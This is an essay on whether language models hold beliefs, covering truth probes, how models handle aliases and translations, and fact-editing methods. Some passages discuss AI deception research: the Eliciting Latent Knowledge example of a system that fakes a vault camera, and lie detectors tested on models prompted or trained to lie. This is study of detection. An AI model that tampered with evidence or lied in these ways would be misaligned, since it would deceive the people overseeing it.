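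Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the simpler Alice experiment may have detected only whether the word for her opinion, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself. But if a model does represent other people's opinions, stricter consistency tests will not help much to distinguish them from the truth, because a person's opinions can be about as consistent. Representing what different groups believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and "most people accept this" could be one of the features it learns.

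*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described the problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look good too. The system's internal states must somehow reflect the tampering, since it predicts the resulting video correctly. So we would like to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those states.

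We can train the reporter only on cases where people can tell what happened, and two different reporters would get all of those cases right. One, the direct translator, reports what the system's internal states imply about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when we need the reporter. If the people who label the data make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

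In Othello, positions with white to move were enough to separate "black" from "mine". Here, researchers could stage a theft, fake the video, and label the example using what they know. That would rule out a reporter that predicts what a viewer of the video would think, but not one that predicts what the researchers think.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the premise that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its states are defective only when they lead to bad predictions. Further training on human ratings can change this if the raters reward truthful answers. But raters reward what they *take* to be true, so the same ratings would equally support the view that the model's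 states are supposed to match the raters' opinions.

### Four standards for a belief

Neither accuracy nor consistency is enough by itself, and the two philosophers who ran the negation test went on to ask what else a belief requires. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief:

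- Accuracy: what we read off the representation should mostly be correct on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings should respect logic and probability, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
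- Use: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

The standard of use seems the most likely to distinguish "true" from "generally accepted". A model planning a route needs information about which roads exist, while a model imitating a typical traveller needs information about which roads people think exist. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. However, everyone accepts that umbrellas keep people dry, so to separate the two predicates the test would have to use a truth that most people reject.

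Herrmann and Levinstein concede that we understand too little about how models produce their output to test use thoroughly. A model trying to deceive us benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but will behave very differently.

### Probes since 2025

The early experiments used older models and mostly examined a few layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four newer but still small models. In their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked truths below falsehoods, as if the "not" were missing. In the middle layers, the probes worked for both kinds of sentence.

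So negation is no longer a general objection to truth probes. Poulis and colleagues link their early-layer result to the earlier failures, but it can hardly explain them fully, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from near the end of the network and their probes' answers were poor rather than reversed.

Poulis and colleagues also used sentences that are true without being widely believed, because hardly anyone has considered them. Some were sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and others stated how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on single sums separated true from false statements about individual cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on sums probably didn't teach the probe to detect what is commonly believed, but it may have taught it to detect what anyone who checked would accept.

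Probes trained on single facts about cities did much worse on the counts of five cities. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps needed to check a count, which is plausible, since even a probe trained on such counts reached only 0.82. But a probe that responded to familiar facts would also fail on these sentences. The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. When "Is the following correct?" came before a simple fact about a city, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question.

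*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested uniformity on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using probes trained on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The probes failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

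The probes did no better on a dataset designed to separate what is true from what the user expects. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie. A probe for truth should rank these examples backwards and score close to 0, while a probe for what the user expects should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 supports neither label.

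A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general direction for truth alongside more specialised ones. But on the dataset with the dishonest speaker, that probe has to classify true statements as lies, so "honest" is a better description than "true" of what it tracks.

The general direction also did badly by the standard of use. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the specialised directions, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model therefore did not seem to rely on the most uniform representation they found. Herrmann and Levinstein do not say which standard should take priority when uniformity and use conflict.

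Britain's AI Security Institute compared four lie detectors on 31 models and found that all of them worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. The detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities were much less accurate on 13 models trained to lie. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

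### Would Lois Lane count as incoherent?

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence requires the same reading for two sentences "with the same semantic content". They give the example of "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which they say express the same state of affairs. Some probes fail on similar sentences. Garg re-examined linear probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had published in 2023. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and tested on statements that one is smaller, were right 7 per cent of the time on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter model. A probe that only tracked whether the first number was larger would have been wrong every time.

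Training the probes on both kinds of statement helped a great deal. They then correctly classified 97 per cent of translations between Spanish and English, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 49 per cent. The earlier failure is probably a fault of the probes. It gives us no reason to think that the models accept "seven is larger than two" and reject "two is smaller than seven".

Lois accepts "Superman can fly" and rejects "Clark Kent can fly". Both sentences attribute the same ability to the same man, so they seem to describe the same state of affairs. If coherence requires treating sentences that describe the same state of affairs alike, Lois is incoherent, although she only lacks the information that Clark Kent is Superman. If it requires treating sentences with the same meaning alike, she is coherent under Frege's theory of names and incoherent under Salmon's, though Salmon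 does not think she is irrational.

Testing whether two sentences hold in the same possible worlds works no better. Another of Herrmann and Levinstein's pairs is "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". The second sentence is weaker, because it would also be true if the numbers were equal. Both hold in exactly the same possible worlds, but all truths of arithmetic do, so this test has the same problem as Stalnaker's theory.

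It would be better to require the same reading only when anyone who understands both sentences can easily tell, without further information, that they are either both true or both false. This covers the cup and the dog but not Superman and Clark Kent. For co-referring names, we can use the laws of probability, which Herrmann and Levinstein already include in coherence. Let P be the probability that we read off for a sentence. If a is F and b is not F, then a and b must be different things, so:

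P(a is F) − P(b is F) ≤ P(a is F and b is not F) ≤ P(a is not b)

The first step holds because P(a is F) is the probability that a and b are both F plus the probability that only a is, and the first of these cannot exceed P(b is F). Lois is almost certain that Superman is not Clark Kent, so the right-hand side is close to 1 and her two opinions can differ by almost any amount. If a model gives "Superman is Clark Kent" a probability of 0.95, its probabilities for the two sentences about flying may differ by at most 0.05. If a probe that outputs only "true" or "false" labels the identity "true", the rule requires it to give both sentences the same label.

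The probabilities here must be assigned to sentences rather than propositions, because on Salmon's view "Superman is Clark Kent" expresses the same proposition as "Superman is Superman". The name's position must also be transparent, which rules out predicates such as "is believed by Lois to fly". The outputs of the probes that Burns and colleagues trained are not suitable probabilities because, as Levinstein and Herrmann note, the second term of the loss pushes them towards 0 or 1 whatever the model's confidence.

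Names need the same care when researchers measure belief by asking the model. To collect examples of factual lies for training a lie detector, Anthropic first asked a model a question in a neutral context and took its answer as its belief. The researchers then put the model under pressure and counted it as lying if it contradicted that answer. This has a clear advantage over labelling sentences as true or false, because a model that honestly repeats a mistake does not count as lying. But the neutral answer shows what the model believes only as the neutral question words it. If that question was about Clark Kent and the later one is about Superman, opposite answers are a contradiction only if the model accepts that they are the same man.

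## One person under two names, in one language or two

If a model accepts "Superman can fly" and rejects "Clark Kent can fly", it may lack the information that they are the same man. Researchers have begun to test language models on such pairs by changing only the name in a question. Some use two English names, and others use names from two languages. The answer often changes with the name, but lacking the information that both names refer to one person is only one possible reason.

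### David Guetta and Jack Back

On Wikipedia, "NYT" redirects to the article "The New York Times". In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used such redirects to build a set of questions called RedirectQA. They took facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as David Guetta, occupation, DJ. They wrote each question twice, once with the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and once with a redirect to it. Jack Back is a pseudonym of Guetta's, so "What is David Guetta's occupation?" and "What is Jack Back's occupation?" have the same right answer.

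Some redirects are not alternative names, such as a book title that leads to an article about the book's author. Nishida and colleagues therefore kept only 33 types of redirect, including pseudonyms, birth names, initialisms and misspellings, and dropped any name that was also the label of a Wikidata entry. This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions.

They tested 13 models. Ten belonged to the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families, whose training text is public, and the others were Qwen 3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Every model got some facts right under one name and wrong under the other. The models were most consistent when the names differed only in spelling, punctuation or accents, less consistent with common errors, and least consistent with aliases and abbreviations, especially initialisms.

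Pythia-12B, for example, answered that David Guetta is a DJ but that Jack Back is an actor. It gave the same birthplace for "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Sometimes the less official name worked better. Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but it correctly answered that Pepillo II, the same man, plays football. The title of a Wikipedia article is therefore not always the name that elicits the correct answer, and a researcher who asked only about José García Castro would have underestimated what Pythia-12B had learned.

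In a preliminary test with another set of questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7 per cent of 14,489 pairs. It was right only under the article title in 2,821 pairs, only under the redirect in 608, under both names in 4,285, and under neither in 6,775. The 23.7 per cent figure understates the effect, because a model with no information about a subject is wrong under both names. Among pairs with at least one right answer, changing the name changed whether the answer was right 44 per cent of the time.

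To find out whether a model learns facts separately for each name, Nishida and colleagues examined the training text of the ten transparent models. Using software that recognises which person or thing a phrase refers to, they counted how often each subject appeared under any name and how often under the name in the question. If a model stored everything it learned about Jack Back separately from what it learned about David Guetta, the frequency of "David Guetta" should not affect its answers about Jack Back.

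Pythia-12B's accuracy on questions with redirects correlated with both counts. The correlation was 0.146 with the subject's total frequency when the name's own frequency was held constant, and 0.064 with the name's frequency when the total was held constant. For article titles, the two correlations were 0.148 and −0.009. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model's access to a fact depends partly on the name used but is not tied to a single name.

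That seems right, but these correlations are small and don't show that the model connects the names. The software probably misses some uses of rare names, so a subject's total frequency may partly make up for errors in the count for one name. Answers to questions about famous people may also be easier to guess.

### Three questions

Pythia-12B's answer that Jack Back is an actor does not strictly contradict its answer that Guetta is a DJ, since one man can be both. The model may also have had no view about Jack Back. The models had to give a short answer without reasoning first, and "actor" is a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar name. To find out more, we need to ask about the same property under both names, and whether the names refer to the same person.

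Suppose a and b are the same thing, which is F. A researcher can ask three questions: "Is a F?", "Is b F?" and "Is a the same as b?" The researcher should ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model cannot use one answer to work out the next, and repeat it several times. In the table below, "unsettled" means the model answers "I don't know" or gives varying answers.

| Is a F? | Is b F? | Is a the same as b? | What the answers suggest |
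|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Ignorance of the identity, as with Lois Lane |
| Yes | Unsettled | No | Ignorance of the identity |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignorance of the identity, although it makes no difference to F |
| Yes | No | Yes | Inconsistency |
| Yes | Unsettled | Yes | Failed recall |
| Yes | No or unsettled | Unsettled | Either ignorance of the identity or failed recall |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No problem with these two names |
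| No | No | Yes | A consistent mistake about F |

The patterns with "no" and "yes" in the first two columns are the same with a and b exchanged.

A model that says "yes, no, no" about Guetta and Jack Back is wrong about the world but reasons as well as Lois does. One that says "yes, no, yes" contradicts itself. One that says "yes, unsettled, yes" does not contradict itself, but it has not used the information it has to answer the second question.

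The third row is easy to overlook. A model may take Guetta and Jack Back for two men and still correctly say that each is a DJ. Asking about their occupations would then not reveal the mistake, but asking where each was born might.

The rule for probabilities that applied to Lois also makes this test more precise. Suppose a model gives "Guetta is a DJ" a probability of 0.98, "Jack Back is a DJ" 0.30, and "Jack Back is Guetta" 0.90. The first two differ by 0.68, but in a coherent model they could differ by at most 0.10, the probability that Guetta and Jack Back are different men. A model that had merely failed to recall something would also be incoherent under this rule if, for instance, it gave the second sentence 0.50. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher could put all three questions to the model in one conversation and let it reason. A model that had merely failed to recall something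 should correct itself, whereas one that still gives all three answers is inconsistent in a stronger sense.

The third question may be too hard for a weak model. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions of this kind, such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for 33.4 per cent of the true pairs and 28.9 per cent of the false pairs, which were made by changing one letter of a name or substituting a similar person or thing. A "no" is therefore almost no evidence that the model takes the two names to refer to different things, and anyone who uses the test needs false pairs as a control.

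Models gave the most consistent factual answers when two names differed only in spelling, yet Pythia-12B recognised only 30.5 per cent of those pairs as the same, compared with 38.6 per cent of aliases and abbreviations. A model can apparently treat two names alike without being able to identify them as names for the same thing. Nishida and colleagues report the recognition results by type of name and don't match them with the factual answers for each pair, so we cannot tell how many of Pythia-12B's errors belong in each row of the table.

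### Do different names for one thing cluster together?

Researchers can also approach the third question by looking at the network's activations. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentions of the same person or thing produce similar activations. They used about 160,000 English sentences that mention 7,877 people, places and organisations under various names. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row and recorded the activation at the end of the name in the second copy, so that the activation could reflect the whole sentence. They then reduced each activation to 20 numbers.

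The measure has four steps:

1. Average the activations for all mentions of one entity, such as Barack Obama, to find that entity's centre.
2. Assign every mention to the entity whose centre is nearest. The mentions assigned to one centre form a cluster.
3. Calculate the cluster's purity, the share of its mentions that belong to its most common entity, and its inverse purity, the share of the entity's own mentions that ended up in its cluster.
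4. Combine purity *P* and inverse purity *I* into a single score, 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*), which is 1 if the clusters match the entities perfectly.

Suppose nine of ten mentions of Obama and three mentions of Joe Biden are nearest to Obama's centre. The cluster has 12 mentions, so its purity is 9/12, or 0.75. Its inverse purity is 9/10, and the combined score is about 0.82. A network that treated "Obama" and "the 44th president" as two unrelated people would score lower on inverse purity, while one that confused Obama with Biden would score lower on purity.

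Sakata and colleagues also measured how varied an entity's names are. For each pair of names, they counted the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other and divided by the length of the longer name. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one letter out of five, or 0.2. Averaged over the range from similar to very different names, the five models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, well above word vectors that don't use context.

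In Llama 2 7B, this average was 0.3 before the first layer, rose to 0.81 by layer 8 and was lower at layers 16 and 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the later layers lose some of the grouping because they are preparing to predict the next word. So even for one pair of names, a researcher asking whether the network represents them alike needs to specify the layer.

All the models did noticeably worse when an entity's names had little spelling in common (an average difference above 0.8). Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on the Basque basketball club Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Mentions of the club were therefore badly mixed up with those of other entities, scattered over several clusters, or both.

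These scores are better evidence that a network can tell entities apart than that it has learned which names are equivalent. Mentions of one club tend to occur in similar sentences, which could bring the activations together even if the network had never connected the names. Context clearly has a large effect, since by layer 8 the network separates mentions of Georgia the country from those of Georgia the American state. Replacing "Taugrés" with an invented name in the same sentences would be a useful control. If the activations landed just as close to the club's centre, the clustering would be due to the context. The method that reduced each activation to 20 numbers also uses labels to choose the dimensions that best separate the groups. The score therefore measures how well the mentions can be separated, much as a probe would, and not how far apart they were originally.

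Separate clusters of activations would not prove ignorance of the identity either. Someone who learns that Superman is Clark Kent may still think of him differently in his two roles, and a network could likewise keep two clusters while linking them when necessary.

Sakata and colleagues did find a connection with behaviour. They asked Llama 2 7B to complete sentences about when organisations were founded and where their headquarters are. The most common answer made up, on average, 71 per cent of the answers for 20 organisations that each had similar names, and 39 per cent for 20 that each had very different names. They attribute the difference to the confusion among the activations, but the two groups contained different organisations, and the model may have known less about the second group under any name.

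### One fact in two languages

Translation supplies many co-referring names. A multilingual model could in principle be like Kripke's Pierre, who never connects "Londres" with "London". To look for such cases, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject's name with its equivalent in another language, such as Arabic or Tamil. They then compared the model's predictions for the next words. Across 52 languages, consistency was usually lower when the other language was unlike English. In two of the three kinds of model they tested, a difference in script had the largest effect.

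Ai and colleagues present this as an application of Frege's theory, from which they take the principle that the knowledge a sentence conveys depends on what its parts refer to. But Frege also gave names senses, so he would expect a consistent answer only from a model that knows the two names refer to the same person. The test therefore needs the third question as well.

In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models for 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and also asked them to translate the names of each fact's subject and object. Translating a Japanese name for France as "France" amounts to saying that the two names refer to the same country. Averaged over all pairs of languages, Gemma 3 12B gave the right answer in both languages for 64 per cent of the facts, but by the researchers' definition it had matched the names for more than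 99 per cent.

Liu and colleagues counted a fact's names as matched if the model could translate either the subject or the object in either direction, so it could fail to translate the subject and still pass by translating the object. The 36 per cent of facts that the model did not get right in both languages also include those it got wrong in both. Its average accuracy in a single language was 73 per cent, which implies that it was right in only one language for about 18 per cent of the facts and wrong in both for another 18 per cent. Even so, the result suggests that most of these failures are not like Pierre's, because the model can usually translate at least one of the names.

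Liu and colleagues then added the subject's English name in brackets after its name in the original language. Of the facts that Gemma 3 12B got right in at least one of two languages, the share it got right in both rose from 78 to 83 per cent. For OLMo 2 13B, trained mainly on English, it rose from 39 to 55 per cent. The added name shows a model that could not translate the original name that both refer to the same subject. If the model could already translate it, the English name must help in some other way, perhaps by prompting the model to use what it learned in English.

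The questions in this study are about facts that may appear in a model's training data in many languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests facts that a model probably learned in only one. Its 384 questions are based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For instance, Tobias Meister regularly dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German, which is well known in Germany but seldom mentioned elsewhere. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in its original language, it also answered correctly in another language 65 per cent of the time.

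In a related model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate of transfer rose from 62 to 70 per cent when the prompt named the language in which the fact was documented, and to 76 per cent when the prompt also gave the title of the article. The rate was 96 per cent when the prompt included the relevant passage in its original language. So the model could nearly always understand the question and connect it with a text in another language, but it often failed to retrieve the fact from memory.

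A model may hold the same opinion in two languages even when it answers wrongly in one of them. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with an article only in Hindi, was established. In Hindi it correctly and confidently answered 1992. In other languages its answers varied widely but centred on about the same year. The researchers estimate that around 90 per cent of ECLeKTic questions follow this pattern for the five models in the study, including GPT-5. For these questions, the average of ten answers in other languages was about as close to the average in the original language as correct answers are to one another.

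This measure may overstate how similar answers are when the answer is a name, because it compares numerical summaries of the answers' meaning, and the summaries for two German actors could be quite similar. But the finding matters for the three-question test. At its usual settings, Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. When the researchers turned off the randomness in its choice of words, its answer was 1986 every time. Anyone who had asked only with the randomness off would have recorded a firm but false belief, when the model was unsettled.

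Many features inside the networks are common to several languages. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and Claude answered in the language of the question. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on different mixtures of five languages and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages. In their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were the most widely shared, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language. The same was true of a model trained without English. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* similarly found that features common to at least nine of 15 languages were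 concentrated in the early to middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

This helps explain how a model can have a fact but fail to state it in a particular language. Harrasse and colleagues trace some failures outside English to weak features in the late layers, where the model turns a shared representation back into words, and others to early layers that piece together words split into fragments. However, the examples they examined in detail were mostly everyday words, such as the names of seasons. A feature for smallness that responds in three languages does not show that the network has one representation for a person with three names.

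### Is failed recall a failure of belief?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model *encodes* a fact if it answers correctly more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia text up to the answer. It *knows* the fact if it answers correctly more than half the time on every one of four ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without a chance to reason first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Two of the four questions ask for the subject instead of the object, so some of these failures concern facts learned in only one direction.

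People still believe something when they can't bring it to mind. If someone asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and "Oasis" is on the tip of your tongue, you believed all along that it was Oasis. Calderon and colleagues also compare models to people in this way, without claiming that models think as people do.

But their test for encoding is easier to pass than an ordinary test for belief. A schoolchild who can finish a line of Latin verse need not believe it, or even understand it. The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models have more than a memorised text. When allowed to reason, models designed to do so recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of facts they had not encoded. They could therefore use much of the stored information outside the passage where they had learned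 it. Probes might help with the remaining facts. *Fair Fact-Checking* describes a probe for each language that tests whether the activations contain information about a claim's truth before the model gives its verdict.

The two definitions differ in the same way as the two denials Kaplan distinguished in Ralph's case. A model encodes a fact if *some* prompt brings it out, but knows the fact only if it succeeds with *all* the questions. The same choice arises with names. Suppose a model says that David Guetta is a DJ but has no settled answer about Jack Back, another name Guetta uses. On the relational reading, "the model believes of Jack Back that he is a DJ" can still be true, because the model believes it of that man under the name "David Guetta". On the notional reading, "the model believes that Jack Back is a DJ" is at best doubtful.

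If the model also accepts that Jack Back is Guetta, one could say that it implicitly believes both things, since the conclusion takes a single step. That seems reasonable if the model does take the step when it has time to reason. But the answer it actually gives is more useful than the belief it could reach for predicting what it will do when the name "Jack Back" comes up in the middle of a task. Failed recall is therefore evidence against a notional report of what the model believes at that moment, but not against the claim that it has the information.

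### Do larger models remove the problem?

Larger models are usually more consistent. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the facts that a Gemma 3 model got right in at least one of two languages it got right in both. The share was 51 per cent for the model with 1 billion parameters and 78 per cent for the one with 12 billion. Anthropic found that larger models share more of their internal features between languages. In RedirectQA, larger models in several families handled changes of name better, though this did not hold for every model or type of name.

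Part of this improvement comes from learning more facts, not from connecting names better. When Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, the number of questions answered correctly in both languages kept rising with size. The share of known facts that carried over to another language mostly levelled off at 14 billion parameters, and was only about seven percentage points higher in a model five times larger. Ai and colleagues also found limited gains from size, although none of their models had more than about 10 billion parameters.

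More recent models still have the problem. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* compared answers across languages in four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and found that they differed most about people's occupations and cities of origin and least about capital cities. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly as many facts from little-read Wikipedia pages as from popular ones, but directly recalled 63 per cent of the encoded facts from little-read pages, compared with 85 per cent from popular ones. Rare aliases may cause similar trouble, since a model has few opportunities to learn to respond to them.

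Reasoning seems to help more than size alone. With reasoning, the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded but could not recall fell to 11 or 12 per cent. None of the models in RedirectQA reasoned before answering, so a current model that does would probably fail on aliases less often than they did. Averaging several answers, as Piratla and colleagues did, also narrows the gap between languages.

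Developers can train models directly for consistency, which is a different goal from accuracy. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of further training on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on similar questions but not the greatest consistency. The gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to questions the model had to answer in its own words.

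All these remedies address failed recall, and some would probably reduce inconsistency too. But they can't supply the fact that two names belong to one person if a model has never had the chance to learn it. If a musician releases records under a secret pseudonym, even a model with perfect recall and perfect logic may believe that the musician is French and have no opinion about the nationality of the person behind the new name. The name's position in a notional report of the model's beliefs would then be opaque for the same reason as in reports about Lois.

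## The Eiffel Tower in Rome: whether a changed fact reaches other descriptions

Substitution is a rule for sentences, but it is also an inference a reasoner can make. Anyone who knows that a is b, and then learns that b is F, can conclude that a is F. To test whether language models make this inference, researchers give a model a new fact under one name or description and ask for it under another. Some change the model's weights directly, and others train it on new sentences.

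### Moving the tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as the location of a landmark. In the best-known demonstration of their method, the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome. To locate the fact, they run the model three times on an unfinished sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

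1. In the first run, the model predicts "Paris", and they record all its activations.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the input for the words "The Eiffel Tower", which usually makes the model get the city wrong.
3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its recorded value, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

They repeat the third run for every layer and every position in the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect went through the part of the layer that processes each position separately, and little went through the attention heads.

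Meng and colleagues inferred that these middle layers work like a lookup table. Reading a name produces a list of numbers, the key, and a weight matrix turns the key into another list, the value, which carries information about the thing named. Their editing method, ROME, also has three steps:

1. Find the key *k* for "Eiffel Tower" by averaging over about 50 texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value *v* that makes the model say "Rome" when asked for the city, but hardly changes how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a".
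3. Change the weight matrix in one layer so that it turns *k* into *v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

They tested this on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, GPT-2 XL nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the original answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit.

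Chalmers describes this as in effect editing a system's beliefs. He adds that the edited model advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect of someone who believed it was there. Since the edit changes weights, the belief would be a standing one, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives some supporting evidence from inside a network. After the same edit, features linked to Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and those linked to French history disappeared. But these features may only reflect that the model is about to say "Rome".

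### "Cheese" and "fromage"

In *But is it really in Rome?*, Thibodeau (2022) found that the edit worked only if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt mentioned Rome but not the tower, the edited model talked about the Colosseum. When prompted about Paris, it still placed the tower there too. The Colosseum result is weak evidence of inconsistency, because a model that placed the tower in Rome could still reasonably mention the Colosseum. The Paris result is a real inconsistency. Meng and colleagues had warned that their edits work in one direction, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

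Thibodeau also edited GPT-2 to give cow dung instead of milk as the source of cheese. The edit had no effect on "fromage", which means the same as "cheese", but it sometimes changed the answers for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", which have different meanings.

The arithmetic of the edit explains how this can happen. Let *W* be the original weight matrix, and let *k′* be the key for some other word. From the update rule that Meng and colleagues give, the edited matrix turns *k′* into

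*Wk′* + *s*(*v* − *Wk*), where *s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k′* / (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*

Here *C* is a fixed matrix that records how keys vary in ordinary text. If *k′* is the same as *k*, then *s* is 1 and the result is *v*, as intended. If *s* is close to 0, the other word keeps its old value. The number *s* measures how similar the two keys are, not whether the words refer to the same thing. An edit to "cheese" therefore carries over to "fromage" only if GPT-2 already processed the two words alike, or if later layers connect them.

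GPT-2 learned mainly from English text, so it may never have connected "fromage" with "cheese". In that case it resembles Pierre, and the edit reveals ignorance rather than bad reasoning. The third question of the three-question test, whether the two terms stand for the same thing, would help to decide whether this is the case.

Descriptions gave similar results. Thibodeau edited a model to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model output "English" when the prompt named her, but still output "French" when the prompt described her by one of her films. These were a handful of trials on small models, and Thibodeau warns that the results vary with the prompt.

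An edit can also change what a description refers to. "The tallest tower in Paris" refers to the Eiffel Tower, but the phrase would refer to something else if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. A model that still places "the tallest tower in Paris" in Paris after the edit has therefore made no mistake. A fair test needs another name, or a description that does not depend on the edited fact. Describing Darrieux by a film she was in meets this requirement, because changing her mother tongue does not change who was in the film.

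### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, turned such trials into a large benchmark, RippleEdits. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the benchmark's six tests check whether the change spreads to facts that should follow from it. The other two check that it doesn't change facts it shouldn't, such as who Prince's mother is. The first score below is the lowest in any setting they tried, and the rest are for GPT-2 edited with ROME.

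| Test | What the edited model has to complete | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | At least 86.8 |
| Other descriptions | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 |
| Logical consequences | The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 26.5 |

The first two rows both test substitution, since Prince was also called Prince Roger Nelson and founded Paisley Park Records. The edit reached other names but mostly failed to reach descriptions. Cohen and colleagues counted a question only if the unedited model had answered it correctly, which would have excluded any name the model could not already use. This could explain why the edit reached other names even though models have trouble with David Guetta's pseudonym, Jack Back. Some of the other names, like Prince Roger Nelson,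 also contain the original name, which may give them similar keys.

The same filter makes the poor score for descriptions more informative. The model could complete the sentence about the founder's sibling before the edit, so ignorance of who the founder was probably doesn't explain its failure afterwards. The model may have learned the original answer as a separate fact, which the edit left unchanged, or the edit may have disrupted how the model gets from the description to the answer.

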